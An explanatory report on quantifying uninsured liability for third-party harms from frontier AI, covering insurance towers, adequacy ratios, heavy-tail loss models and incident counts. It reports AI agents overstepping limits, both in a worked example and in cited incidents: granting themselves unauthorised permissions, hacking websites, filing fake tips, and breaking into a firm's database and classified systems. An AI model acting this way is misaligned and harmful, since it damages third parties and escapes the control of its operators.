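# Quantifying Uninsured Liability for Third-Party Harms from Advanced AI Systems

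## What uninsured liability means and why it is measured

When a company owes damages for an event, its uninsured liability is the part its insurance does not pay. The company must pay that part itself, and if it cannot, the people it harmed are not fully compensated. This has long been a problem in industries such as nuclear power and hazardous waste transport, where one accident can cause third parties losses greater than the operator is worth. It is now a problem for artificial intelligence because AI agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks with little human supervision, have begun to do damage outside the companies that build and use them. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* describes agents that hacked into websites and one that submitted fake tips about unsolved murders. Much of the concern is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable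 general-purpose AI models.

### Following the money after one accident

Suppose a retailer sets an AI agent, running on a frontier developer's model, to work on its stock system. The agent grants itself permissions nobody gave it, gets into the network of a hosting company that the retailer shares with 400 other firms, and corrupts their records. None of those firms has ever dealt with the developer. The sums that follow are invented, but the events are plausible. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes a disclosure by Anthropic, developer of the Claude models, that models have been observed "granting themselves permissions they had not been given", and lists a cyberattack spreading through a shared vendor among the losses that insurance may have to cover.

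The 400 firms lose $2 billion in total from repairs, ruined stock and missed sales. This is third-party harm, meaning loss to people who are neither the insured company nor its insurer. The firms sue the developer. The court orders it to pay $1.2 billion and rejects the other $800 million of claims, mostly for lost sales that were too indirect to be legally recoverable. The compensable damages, meaning the part of a harm for which a court would order payment, are therefore $800 million less than the harm.

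The developer holds liability policies that add up to $500 million, which require it to pay the first $20 million of the judgment itself. The insurer responsible for the top $100 million of coverage refuses to pay because its policy excludes losses caused by AI. The other insurers pay their $400 million in full. The uninsured liability is the remaining $800 million of the $1.2 billion judgment, including the first $20 million. The developer can raise $500 million towards it by spending its cash and selling its assets, which leaves the developer insolvent and $300 million of the judgment unpaid.

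Some of the harmed firms also have their own insurance, which pays $200 million towards the losses that the court refused to count. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers generally expect AI developers' liability policies and other businesses' own policies to respond, together, to most or all of the AI perils seen so far. In the example, the developer's insurers pay $400 million, the developer pays $500 million and the harmed firms' insurers pay $200 million. The firms themselves bear the remaining $900 million.

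### The vocabulary of insurance

First-party insurance pays the policyholder for its own losses, as the harmed firms' policies did. Liability insurance pays other people when the policyholder is legally responsible for harming them, and typically also pays for the legal defense. The policyholder pays a premium for either kind. The premium is set in advance and usually buys a year of cover.

A large company buys several types of liability insurance, each covering different claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) defines commercial general liability insurance as covering claims for bodily injury and property damage, errors and omissions insurance as covering claims over mistakes in professional services, and directors and officers insurance as covering claims that executives mismanaged the company. A developer could therefore have a lot of directors and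 officers cover but little cover for claims from 400 firms with corrupted records.

The limit is the most that an insurer will pay. Policies typically state an aggregate limit for the whole year, often with a lower limit for each claim and sometimes with sublimits for particular scenarios, such as a failure of critical infrastructure. Once claims have used up the aggregate limit, the policyholder bears any further losses that year. If the developer in the example had already drawn $300 million for an earlier accident in the same year, its insurers would have owed the 400 firms only $100 million. The deductible is the part of a covered loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. The developer's $20 million was a self-insured retention, which is similar to a deductible. Under a retention, the policyholder usually handles these smaller losses itself, including legal defense,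 and the amount does not count toward the policy limit.

An exclusion removes a named risk from a policy's coverage. Bloomberg Law's article advises policyholders to examine the words that link the loss to the AI. An exclusion of any claim "arising out of" the use of AI ordinarily removes more coverage than an exclusion of claims "for" an AI system's errors.

A single insurer will rarely take on $500 million of one company's liability, so brokers stack policies from several insurers into a tower. The insurer at the bottom pays until it reaches its limit, then the next one up pays. Each layer can have its own terms, which is how the top layer in the example could exclude AI when the layers below did not. Trout and colleagues describe a similar American scheme for nuclear accidents, in which commercial insurers pay first, the nuclear industry collectively pays next, and the government serves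 as a backstop for both.

Insurers buy reinsurance, which is insurance from other insurers, so that they can write larger policies than their own capital would support. Reinsurance doesn't give an injured firm anyone else to sue, but it affects how much total coverage a tower can provide. It also connects policies that look separate, because the same few reinsurers may back many of them. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of deployments, by Trout and colleagues' count, so one defect could bring claims against the developer, the retailer and many other users in the same week, which insurers call accumulation risk.

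Many policies that might cover an AI accident do not mention AI. If a policy covers property damage from a company's operations and neither includes nor excludes AI, any cover it gives for AI losses is called silent cover. The policyholder may well be paid, but the insurer never priced the risk and has a strong reason to dispute the claim. Hindustan Times reported that the broker Aon puts the vast majority of insured AI risk in this category.

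Affirmative cover, by contrast, names AI losses and commits the insurer to pay for them. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes a policy that the insurer Cowbell plans to sell to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027. The policy is designed for cases in which an AI agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, and it addresses both the buyer's own losses and claims by third parties. It might suit a small retailer but is no use to a frontier developer. Affirmative cover is not always broader than silent cover, because the insurer must define the risks it names. Some policies in Bloomberg Law's article cover a model only if the buyer has declared it in advance and uses it for its declared purpose. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*,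 insurance against cyberattacks went through the same stages, beginning with silent cover in ordinary policies, followed by a spread of exclusions and then a dedicated market.

### Gap, uninsured liability and uncompensated harm

The insurance gap is a company's required cover (the liability insurance it ought to hold under a given standard) minus its actual cover (what its insurance would pay for the harm in question), or zero if actual cover is larger. The developer's actual cover is $400 million, because the layer with the AI exclusion would not pay. If a regulator requires $1 billion, the developer's gap is $600 million, both before and after the accident.

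Uninsured liability arises only after a harmful event. It equals the damages owed minus what the insurers pay, which is $800 million in the example. Uncompensated harm is harm that nobody pays for, either because no one is liable or because the liable party has run out of money. The 400 firms were left with $900 million of uncompensated harm. Changing one fact at a time shows how much the figures can differ.

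| Case (all sums in $ million) | Insurance gap | Uninsured liability | Uncompensated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example as told | 600 | 800 | 900 |
| The developer has ample assets | 600 | 800 | 600 |
| The court finds nobody liable | 600 | 0 | 1,800 |
| The regulator requires only $400 million | 0 | 800 | 900 |

An uninsured developer with ample assets still pays a judgment in full. Something similar happened when Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit. Its insurance did not cover the whole sum, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy, wrote in Tufts Now that the company was reportedly using some of its own funds, though how much was unclear. Anthropic raised more than $100 billion from investors in November 2026, according to WGCU's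 *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so it can absorb a bill of that size.

Where the court finds nobody liable, the developer's uninsured liability is zero and the victims are worse off than in any other row. This could happen. Eastland (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that American courts have few precedents on who must pay when an agent goes wrong. The question is harder because the developer and the user both shape what a model does. A harmed firm might sue both and lose both cases. No amount of liability insurance would help it then, because a liability insurer pays only what its policyholder owes.

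The last row shows that a company can meet its insurance requirement exactly and still owe hundreds of millions that no insurer will pay, if the requirement was low or the accident was unusually bad.

Uninsured liability can also be stated as a yearly average. For each possible event *i*, take its yearly probability *p*, the damages owed *D* and the insurance payment *C*, and add up over all events:

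expected uninsured liability = Σ *pᵢ* × max(0, *Dᵢ* − *Cᵢ*)

If the accident in the example has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year, it adds $8 million to this total. An insurer can use such an average to set a premium, but it far understates the liability in a year when the accident happens.

### Why anyone wants the number

For the 400 firms, a court judgment is worth only what the developer and its insurers can pay. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argued that a large enough catastrophe, or a collapse in investor confidence, would leave AI companies insolvent, with victims or taxpayers covering the remaining losses. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, so his case for more of it deserves some caution, but his point about insolvency holds regardless. A government that might have to compensate the victims has reason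 to estimate the cost beforehand.

The shortfall can also change how a company behaves before any accident. A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full the damages that a court may order against it, even with its liability insurance. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 in assets who might cause $100,000 of harm. He stands to lose $30,000 whether the harm is $30,000 or $100,000, so the threat of a lawsuit does too little to deter him from dangerous activities or to make him careful when he engages in them. He also has little reason to insure, because seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that he would never have borne. The amount of insurance a company chooses to buy is therefore poor evidence of how much harm it could do. In economists' formal models, the behavior of judgment-proof companies depends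 on the liability rule and on what insurers can observe.

Investors also have reason to measure uninsured liability, because it comes out of the company's assets and so reduces the value of its shares. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so victims bear whatever the company's assets can't cover. Hindustan Times noted that investors also take some comfort from the existence of a policy, since it shows that an outsider has assessed the risk and agreed to bear part of it. But a small policy can provide that comfort while leaving most of the liability uninsured.

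Finally, a government that makes insurance compulsory must set the amount of cover. Laws already do this for drivers and for firms that transport hazardous waste, and *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) showed why the amount matters. A person with $100,000 in assets and a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm creates an expected harm of $10,000, but without insurance he expects to pay only $1,000, which is 1 percent of his assets. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover at a fair price, he pays a premium of $5,000 and has more reason to consider whether the activity is worth it.

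A higher requirement is not always better, however, because it can exclude people whose activity does more good than harm but who cannot afford the premium. Compulsory cover may also make policyholders less careful if insurers cannot observe how much care they take. Most of the statutes Shavell examined let a party make up any shortfall in its insurance with its own assets, so a rich developer might need no liability insurance under such a rule.

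### The order of the calculation

1. Define required cover and actual cover, and the ratio between them that measures adequacy.
2. Estimate how large AI losses could be, and how likely.
3. Turn the harm into the damages that a developer would owe.
4. Set the required cover, with the practice of other hazardous industries as a guide.
5. Establish which AI harms insurers are able to cover.
6. Find out how much cover AI companies and their customers hold.
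7. Count what could pay above the insurance limit, beginning with the developer's own assets.
8. Subtract, for frontier developers, and judge how much weight the result can bear.

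## How required cover, actual cover and the adequacy ratio are defined

The adequacy ratio is a company's actual cover divided by its required cover. In the example of the 400 firms, the developer's insurers would pay $400 million and the regulator required $1 billion, so the ratio was 40 percent. Most of the difficulty is in setting the required cover, which is how much liability insurance a company ought to hold. Actual cover of $400 million can look generous or trivial depending on that amount.

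Insurance economists have had the same problem with floods, earthquakes and the deaths of breadwinners. They call the shortfall a protection gap but calculate it in different ways.

### Protection gaps in other kinds of insurance

The simplest way to calculate uninsured losses is to subtract insured losses from total economic losses. Schernberg (2026), in a report for the Geneva Association, a think tank whose members are the heads of large insurers, defines the disaster protection gap as the uninsured share of economic losses. She reports that natural catastrophes caused about $7.4 trillion of property losses between 1980 and 2025, two thirds of which was uninsured. In 2025, they caused $220 billion of losses. About 49 percent was insured, the highest share that the reinsurer Swiss Re has recorded, according to Claims Journal's *Swiss Re Says Wildfires, Storms, Floods Account for 92% of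 Global Insured* (2026).

On this measure, the accident that hit the 400 firms left a gap of $1.4 billion, because insurers of all kinds paid $600 million of the $2 billion loss. The gap is larger than the $900 million of uncompensated harm because it includes the $500 million that the developer paid victims from its own assets rather than through insurance.

Whether this gap appears to be growing or shrinking depends on the data used. Schanz and Wang (2014) reported in *The Global Insurance Protection Gap* that it had grown over forty years from about 0.02 percent of world GDP to 0.13 percent, based on Swiss Re's loss database. Schanz later reported in *Understanding and Addressing Global Insurance Protection Gaps* that it had shrunk over thirty years from 0.3 percent to 0.2 percent, based on data from Munich Re, another reinsurer.

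Schanz himself prefers to define the gap as the amount of insurance that would be economically beneficial minus the amount people actually buy. This gives a smaller gap, because it often makes sense to bear some losses without insurance. A company with $1 billion in the bank gains little by insuring its laptops, since the premium has to cover the insurer's costs as well as the expected claims. But Schanz concedes that the beneficial amount is subjective and hard to measure, so he compares insured losses with total losses instead. Schernberg similarly writes that governments can help narrow the gap to an "efficient and socially acceptable level", which need not be zero.

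One way to estimate the beneficial amount is to look at how much cover others buy. Schanz and Wang describe a benchmark that takes a country's insurance premiums as a share of GDP and adjusts for income per head and exposure to natural catastrophes. A 2012 report for Lloyd's, the London insurance market, used it to identify 17 underinsured countries with a total shortfall of $168 billion. The benchmark is reliable only if the countries it is based on have adequate cover themselves. Comparing AI developers with one another would have the same weakness, because the comparison would show no gap if all of them held too little insurance.

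Required cover is easier to establish for some commercial policies, such as business interruption insurance. This replaces the income a firm loses while it cannot operate, so a loss adjuster can check the sum insured against the firm's accounts. An AI developer's accounts contain no comparable figure for the harm it might cause to third parties. Schanz and Wang report that the Chartered Institute of Loss Adjusters found 40 percent of business interruption policies were too small, with an average shortfall of 45 percent.

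The idea for the adequacy ratio comes from Swiss Re Institute's *Indexing resilience* (2019), which divides the protection available by the protection needed. For natural catastrophes in 2018, the world needed $292 billion of protection and lacked $222 billion, so the index was 24 percent. These sums are premium equivalents, the yearly premiums that would pay for expected losses. They are much smaller than the payout a single major disaster could require.

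Swiss Re Institute's *Natural catastrophes* put the index at 27.3 percent for 2025, although 49 percent of that year's actual losses were insured. The index uses modelled expected losses, including those from major earthquakes too rare to be well represented in the historical record. In 2018, 87 percent of modelled earthquake exposure was uninsured, compared with 41 percent for storms, so the insured share of actual losses depends a lot on which disasters occur. A developer's record of past claims could mislead in the same way, because its most expensive accidents may not have happened yet.

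Swiss Re Institute also counts different things as protection in different indices. Its mortality index compares what a family would need after its main earner dies with the total of life insurance, savings and social security. By this measure, the institute found that 45 percent of the need was covered worldwide in 2018. Under the same rule, the $500 million the developer could raise from its own assets would count, raising its ratio from 40 percent to 90 percent. The adequacy ratio excludes those assets because they may lose much of their value in the same accident that creates the liability, and other creditors may have claims on them.

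### Carrying the ratio over to AI liability

The main studies of AI insurance do not appear to define required cover or an adequacy ratio under those names. Both ideas come from the literature on protection gaps. Required cover replaces that literature's "protection needed", and actual cover replaces "protection available". The insurance gap is the difference Schanz defines, except that a stated standard replaces "economically beneficial".

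A homeowner who buys too little flood insurance bears the shortfall himself, but a developer that buys too little liability insurance may leave it to third parties. The amount of cover that is beneficial for the developer can therefore be much less than the amount that is beneficial for everyone. Shavell's judgment-proof person has little reason to buy insurance for his victims' sake, so a standard for third-party harm cannot be based on the amount that companies choose to buy.

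For the same reason, surveys of demand do not measure required cover. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, surveyed 600 people who make or influence corporate insurance decisions in six countries. More than 90 percent saw a need for insurance against AI risks, and over two thirds would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for it. These answers show what businesses that use AI want for themselves, not how much cover would compensate the people whom a frontier developer's model might harm.

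Other AI studies use the word "gap" for different things. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) compares 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and classifies the insurers' position on each as affirmative, silent, excluded or not publicly addressed. It identifies where cover is missing but does not estimate the shortfall in dollars. Trout and colleagues warn of a growing "coverage gap" and argue that affirmative AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030. A limit of a few billion dollars would be ample under some standards of required cover and far too small under others.

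*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) defines an "insurability gap" for a task done by an AI agent. The gap is the sum of the expected insurance claim, a charge for the worst outcomes, and the costs of supervision and administration, minus what the task is worth to the buyer. If the gap is above zero, the task is not worth automating and insuring. The formula therefore tests whether one deployment makes economic sense, and a company could pass that test on every task while holding far too little cover for a catastrophe.

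### Working out actual cover

The insurance payment on a single claim depends on the retention and the limit:

insurance payment = min(limit, max(0, damages − retention))

Suppose the developer in the example owes $300 million instead of $1.2 billion. It pays the first $20 million itself as its retention, and its insurers pay the remaining $280 million, which is within its $400 million of usable limits. The formulas below treat actual cover as a single number and leave out the retention, which matters little when damages reach billions of dollars.

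Xu and colleagues start from the same formula. They reduce the payment by any share of the loss that the user has agreed to bear, and again according to how clearly the evidence ties the loss to the agent's actions. A similar discount could allow for disputes over silent cover, but the uninsured amount has to be calculated for each possible outcome and then averaged. If a developer owes $400 million and has a $500 million policy with an 80 percent chance of paying in full and a 20 percent chance of paying nothing, the average uninsured amount is $80 million, because there is a 20 percent chance that all $400 million is uninsured. Subtracting the policy's average payment on a large claim, which is also $400 million, would wrongly give an uninsured amount of zero.

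An insurer might also fail, or have no money independent of the company it insures. European law lets an insurer count reinsurance and similar arrangements when it calculates its capital requirement, but only if it accounts for the risk that the other party will not pay. Measures of actual cover should account for that risk too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes a mandate for frontier developers that would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A captive with no outside reinsurance can raise a policy's stated limit without bringing in any money from outside the group.

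### Choosing a standard for required cover

A company's expected loss can guide its premium, but it would be almost useless as a limit on cover. A developer with a 1 percent yearly chance of owing $3 billion has an expected loss of $30 million a year. Cover limited to $30 million would pay only 1 percent of the damages if the accident happened.

A percentile standard sets required cover at the amount that would be enough in all but the worst years. The best-known example is Solvency II, the European Union's rules on insurers' capital. Article 101, as set out in EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, requires capital equal to the Value-at-Risk of an insurer's own funds at a confidence level of 99.5 percent over one year. Value-at-Risk is the loss that a company has only a stated chance of exceeding, here 0.5 percent. *Solvency Risks*, by the Austrian financial regulator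 FMA, describes this loss as the largest annual loss to expect once every 200 years on average.

Applied to a developer, the standard would set required cover at the amount of damages that the developer has a 0.5 percent chance of exceeding in a year. However, the standard sets capital for insurers, and it covers market losses and borrower defaults as well as insurance claims. An insurer also spreads its risk over thousands of policies, so its total claims vary much less, relative to their average, than the liabilities of one company exposed to a rare disaster. Article 101 does not imply that 99.5 percent is the right level of protection for the victims of an industrial accident.

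A percentile also doesn't measure how large losses are in the years that exceed it. One remedy is to set required cover at the average loss in those years, which actuaries call conditional Value-at-Risk. Xu and colleagues use a version of this in their premium formula, which adds a charge based on the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes.

A regulator could instead choose a worst credible scenario and require enough cover to pay for it. Schanz reports that Lloyd's has modelled cyber incidents with economic losses of up to $53 billion and found that about 90 percent of those losses would be uninsured. The American government uses a related figure, the maximum probable loss, when it licenses space launches. A scenario is easier to discuss than a percentile because people can argue about the events in it, but its probability is often unclear. The regulator also has to specify which losses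 count. Trout and colleagues describe a catastrophe that causes about $100 billion in direct damages and sets off an economic slowdown that erases several trillion dollars of GDP. Cover for the direct damages alone would pay for a small fraction of the total loss.

The required cover depends on the standard chosen, even when everyone uses the same model. Swiss Re Institute (2026) expects insured losses from natural catastrophes of $148 billion in 2026, based on the long-term trend. Its peak scenario is $320 billion, and it estimates a 10 percent chance of a year that bad. The industry would need more than twice as much money to prepare for the peak as for the trend, and a 1-in-200-year standard is much stricter than a 1-in-10-year one.

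Finally, the law can set required cover at a fixed amount. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could make a minimum amount of catastrophe bond cover a condition of a frontier developer's license. Buyers of these bonds put up money in advance as collateral in case a defined catastrophe occurs. A statutory minimum is easy to check, but it may depend more on what insurers can supply or what the industry will accept than on the size of the risk.

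Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends compulsory insurance and a limit on the developer's liability. If the law set the required cover equal to that limit, a developer with the required cover would have no uninsured liability, however large the accident. Victims would bear any losses above the limit unless someone else, such as the government, agreed to pay. Under such a law, a good adequacy ratio would mean that the developer had met its legal duty, but it would not measure how well victims were protected.

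### Uninsured liability when losses have a heavy tail

Let *X* be the damages that a developer owes after an event, *C* its actual cover and *R* its required cover. Then:

adequacy ratio = *C* / *R*

insurance gap = max(0, *R* − *C*)

uninsured liability = max(0, *X* − *C*)

Nobody knows *X* before the event, but its average effect can be calculated from the probability that damages exceed each possible amount *x*. Cover works like a stack of dollars, and the dollar at height *x* is needed only if damages exceed *x*. Adding up these probabilities for all the dollars above *C* gives the average amount that insurance leaves unpaid:

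expected uninsured liability per event = ∫ P(*X* > *x*) d*x*, from *x* = *C* upwards

Multiplying by the yearly chance of an event gives the expected uninsured liability per year, which equals the sum over possible events in the previous section.

The result depends on how quickly P(*X* > *x*) falls as *x* grows. For catastrophes, a common choice is the Pareto distribution, in which very large losses are rare but not negligible:

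P(*X* > *x*) = (*m* / *x*)^*a*, for *x* at or above *m*

Here *m* is the smallest possible loss and *a* is the tail index. A lower index makes very large losses more common. If *m* is $1 billion and *a* is 1.5, about 3 percent of events cost more than $10 billion and 0.1 percent cost more than $100 billion. If *a* is 1.1, the shares are about 8 percent and 0.6 percent.

For a Pareto distribution with *a* above 1, and cover at least as large as *m*, the integral becomes:

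expected uninsured liability per event = *m*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*) / (*a* − 1)

If cover *C* is smaller than the minimum loss *m*, every event exhausts it, so the average uninsured loss per event is the average loss, *a* × *m* / (*a* − 1), minus *C*.

Now take an invented developer with a 1 percent chance each year of a single event, a smallest loss of $1 billion, and $0.3 billion of actual cover. To find its required cover under a percentile standard, let *p* be the yearly chance of an event and *q* the chance of exceeding the cover that the standard tolerates. When *q* is smaller than *p*:

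required cover = *m* × (*p* / *q*)^(1 / *a*)

For a 1-in-200-year standard, *q* is 0.5 percent, so *p* / *q* is 2. With *a* at 1.5, required cover is about $1.6 billion and the adequacy ratio is 19 percent. For a 1-in-10,000-year standard, *p* / *q* is 100, required cover is about $21.5 billion and the ratio is 1.4 percent. The table also includes the other standards and results for a heavier tail. The amounts for the statutory minimum and the scenario are invented.

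| Standard | Required cover, *a* = 1.5 ($bn) | Ratio | Required cover, *a* = 1.1 ($bn) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | 0.03 | 1,000% | 0.11 | 273% |
| Statutory minimum of $1bn | 1.0 | 30% | 1.0 | 30% |
| 1-in-200 year | 1.6 | 19% | 1.9 | 16% |
| Average loss per event | 3.0 | 10% | 11.0 | 2.7% |
| Average loss beyond the 1-in-200 year | 4.8 | 6.3% | 20.7 | 1.5% |
| 1-in-10,000 year | 21.5 | 1.4% | 65.8 | 0.5% |
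| Scenario of $50bn | 50.0 | 0.6% | 50.0 | 0.6% |

The same $0.3 billion of cover is ten times what one standard requires but less than a hundredth of what another does. The yearly chance of exceeding the $50 billion scenario also depends on *a*, and is about 1 in 35,000 when *a* is 1.5 and about 1 in 7,400 when *a* is 1.1.

With *a* at 1.5, the developer's average loss per event is $3 billion, and its expected uninsured liability is $2.7 billion with $0.3 billion of cover. Raising cover to $10 billion reduces that liability to $0.63 billion. With *a* at 1.1, the average loss is $11 billion, and the same increase in cover reduces expected uninsured liability only from $10.7 billion to $7.9 billion. Even $100 billion of cover would leave an expected $6.3 billion uninsured.

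Extra cover does so little in the second case because it makes damages less likely to exceed the cover but increases the average excess when they do. Under a Pareto distribution, damages that exceed *C* do so by an average of *C* / (*a* − 1). For $10 billion of cover, the average excess is $20 billion with *a* at 1.5 and $100 billion with *a* at 1.1.

The price of insurance may be a poor indicator of this. Before the insurer's costs and profit, a fair yearly premium for the extra $9.7 billion of cover is 1 percent of the reduction in expected uninsured liability, or about $21 million when *a* is 1.5 and $28 million when *a* is 1.1. The premiums are fairly close because the insurer's payment stops at the limit, so the difference between the two tails falls mostly on whoever pays above it.

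If *a* is 1 or less, expected uninsured liability is infinite, whatever the limit. But actual damages cannot exceed the value of everything people own, and a court would probably award far less. If *a* is exactly 1 and damages have a ceiling *M*, the expected uninsured liability per event is *m* × ln(*M* / *C*), provided *C* is at least *m*. With $10 billion of cover, this gives $4.6 billion for a ceiling of $1 trillion and $9.2 billion for a ceiling of $100 trillion. The result depends on a ceiling that ordinary accidents would not help anyone estimate.

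### What an adequacy ratio can hide

A developer can meet a percentile standard and still have a large uninsured liability. If the invented developer raised its cover to the 1-in-200 figure of $1.6 billion, its ratio would be 100 percent. The standard allows a 0.5 percent yearly chance that losses exceed cover, and this developer has a 1 percent yearly chance of any event, so half of all events would exceed its cover. With *a* at 1.5, the average excess in those cases would be $3.2 billion.

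If the chance of an event were 0.4 percent instead of 1 percent, the developer would owe nothing in 99.6 percent of years, so a 99.5 percent standard would require no cover, even though the damages from an event would be just as large. A rule based on a percentile can therefore ignore the rarest disasters completely, which is a problem if those are the ones that worry the regulator. Such a rule also makes the required cover very sensitive to the estimated probability, which may be little better than a guess.

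The ratio can be just as insensitive to the shape of the tail. At the 1-in-200 standard, the developer's $0.3 billion gives a ratio of 19 percent when *a* is 1.5 and 15 percent when *a* is 1. Yet expected uninsured liability is $2.7 billion per event in the first case and infinite in the second. A ratio given at a percentile should therefore come with an estimate of the average loss beyond that percentile.

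If a developer with a $10 billion limit causes two $6 billion accidents in one year, a per-event limit covers both, but an aggregate limit leaves $2 billion uninsured. An adequacy ratio that compares the $10 billion with the cover required for a single event would be the same under either type of limit. Two independent accidents in a year would be very unlikely for a company with a 1 percent yearly chance of one, but a defect in a widely used model could cause several accidents before anyone fixed it.

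The shortfall in cover can grow even when the adequacy ratio stays the same. The global protection gap for natural catastrophes widened from $395 billion in 2024 to $424 billion in 2025, according to Swiss Re Institute, while the share of need that insurance covered hardly changed. The gap grew because property and other exposed assets had become more valuable. Similarly, if an AI developer's cover and potential damages both doubled, its ratio would stay the same but its gap would double.

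Averages over a whole market also hide differences within it. Swiss Re Institute's ratio for North America has stayed between 40 and 42 percent since 2015, but in California only 12 percent of residential property policies included earthquake cover in 2024, down from 30 percent in 1994. The same could happen among AI developers. If five companies each need $2 billion of cover, and one holds $10 billion while the other four hold none, their combined ratio is 100 percent. The four uninsured companies still have gaps of $2 billion each, because their victims cannot claim on the fifth company's policy. The market's gap is therefore the sum of each company's gap, calculated separately.

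Even that sum treats the companies' accidents as separate. Xu and colleagues show what changes when a common failure, such as a faulty model update, can strike many policies at once. Let *q* now be the probability of a common failure. As an insurer sells more policies, the variance of its average claim does not fall to zero but towards:

*q* × (1 − *q*) × (average claim in a common failure − average claim otherwise)²

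If *q* is 1 percent and the average claim is $10 million in a common failure and $0.1 million otherwise, the standard deviation settles at about $1 million. That is five times the overall average claim, and selling more policies will not reduce it.

If ten developers each held enough cover for a 1-in-200 year and their accidents were independent, there would be about a 5 percent chance each year that at least one ran out of cover. If one shared flaw caused all their accidents, the chance would be 0.5 percent, but all ten would run out together.

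## How the size and likelihood of AI losses are estimated

The examples so far used invented figures for the yearly chance of an accident (1 percent) and the smallest loss ($1 billion). For a real developer, analysts have to estimate both. Motor insurers can use decades of claims, but AI agents are new, and the accidents that matter most for uninsured liability have not happened yet. Analysts therefore count public incidents, write catastrophe scenarios, ask insurers and experts for their judgment, or test the AI systems.

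### Counting incidents

In the appendix to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026), Trout and colleagues tried to determine whether frontier AI incidents or usage grew faster between 2023 and 2025. Road safety statistics make a similar adjustment by dividing deaths by miles driven, so that a year with more traffic does not automatically look more dangerous.

Their incident index has four parts. One is the number of relevant reports in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile mostly from news stories. Two come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures, which include moderation decisions, banned accounts and reports to an American child protection center. The fourth is lawsuits, for which the team took 415 entries from a George Washington University database, removed four duplicates and kept the 217 cases that involved frontier AI, generative AI or AI agents. Plaintiffs filed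 173 of those cases between 2023 and 2025.

The usage index has five parts: monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the total number of tokens (fragments of text) that models process, and business spending on access to frontier models. Business spending has double weight because the other four mostly reflect consumer use.

The team divided each series by its own 2023 value, averaged the results within each index, and divided incidents by usage. They then repeated the calculation, leaving out one series at a time.

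| Measure | 2025 value (2023 = 1) | Lowest with one series missing | Highest with one series missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 3.77 | 2.54 | 5.94 |
| Usage index | 19.26 | 15.13 | 33.58 |
| Incidents per unit of usage | 0.196 | 0.112 | 0.309 |

Incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80 percent in two years. When the team left out two series at a time, the ratio still fell in 35 of 36 combinations. The exception relied only on the two companies' disclosures, which contain very little data for 2023, and it produced an absurd 146-fold rise.

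The direction of the trend is therefore fairly robust to the choice of data, but its size is not. Only one comparison in the appendix uses incidents and usage from the same company, OpenAI. Between 2024 and 2025, its moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 12 percent, while the combined index fell by an average of 56 percent a year. Single decisions about what to count also have a large effect. The team excluded one bulk removal of shared links in 2024, which would have made up more than 80 percent of the moderation actions that OpenAI took on its own initiative that year.

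Leaving out one series cannot correct a bias that several share. Trout and colleagues suspect that the incident database misses a growing share of failures as they become too routine for the news, which would make AI look safer than it is. Companies also have good reason not to report failures in their own offices. The developers' disclosures probably overstate the danger, because a company that spends more on detection finds more violations, and a banned account may represent a harm that the company prevented. Lawsuit counts depend heavily on definitions. Elsewhere in the same paper, the figure for AI suits by American consumers is about 800 for 2025 alone. Because they have only three annual data points, Trout and colleagues call their conclusion directional rather than definitive.

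Even a perfectly measured ratio of incidents to usage would not be enough to calculate a developer's losses. If usage grows 19-fold while incidents per use fall by 80 percent, total incidents still almost quadruple. The index also weights a lawsuit over a death the same as one over a refund, and public databases rarely record what an incident cost.

The limited evidence on cost suggests that the worst incidents are becoming more expensive. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy that the airline later had to honor. In 2025, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google over false claims in its AI search results. The suit seeks at least $110 million, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), though the court may award far less. Trout and colleagues think that wrongful death suits, which are growing in number, could each settle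 for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

Break-ins by AI agents are easy to count, but their cost is very hard to estimate. Trout and colleagues describe an agent that exploited a flaw in Lilli, an internal AI platform with more than 40,000 users at the consulting firm McKinsey. Within two hours, the agent could read and change the platform's database. This counts as one incident, but Trout and colleagues give no cost for it. If nobody copied or altered anything, the cost might be a few days of engineers' time. If confidential client work had leaked, hundreds of companies could have made claims. The same problem applies to the website hacks by AI agents that Hindustan Times described. Some victims of a break-in may also not discover their losses for months.

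Counts of claims may miss some of the most important evidence. In 2026, the head of the US National Security Agency told senators about a demonstration of Anthropic's Mythos model, which he said "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A demonstration produces no claim, but this one is better evidence of how large a loss could be than a thousand more cases of AI systems inventing refund policies.

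### Building catastrophe scenarios

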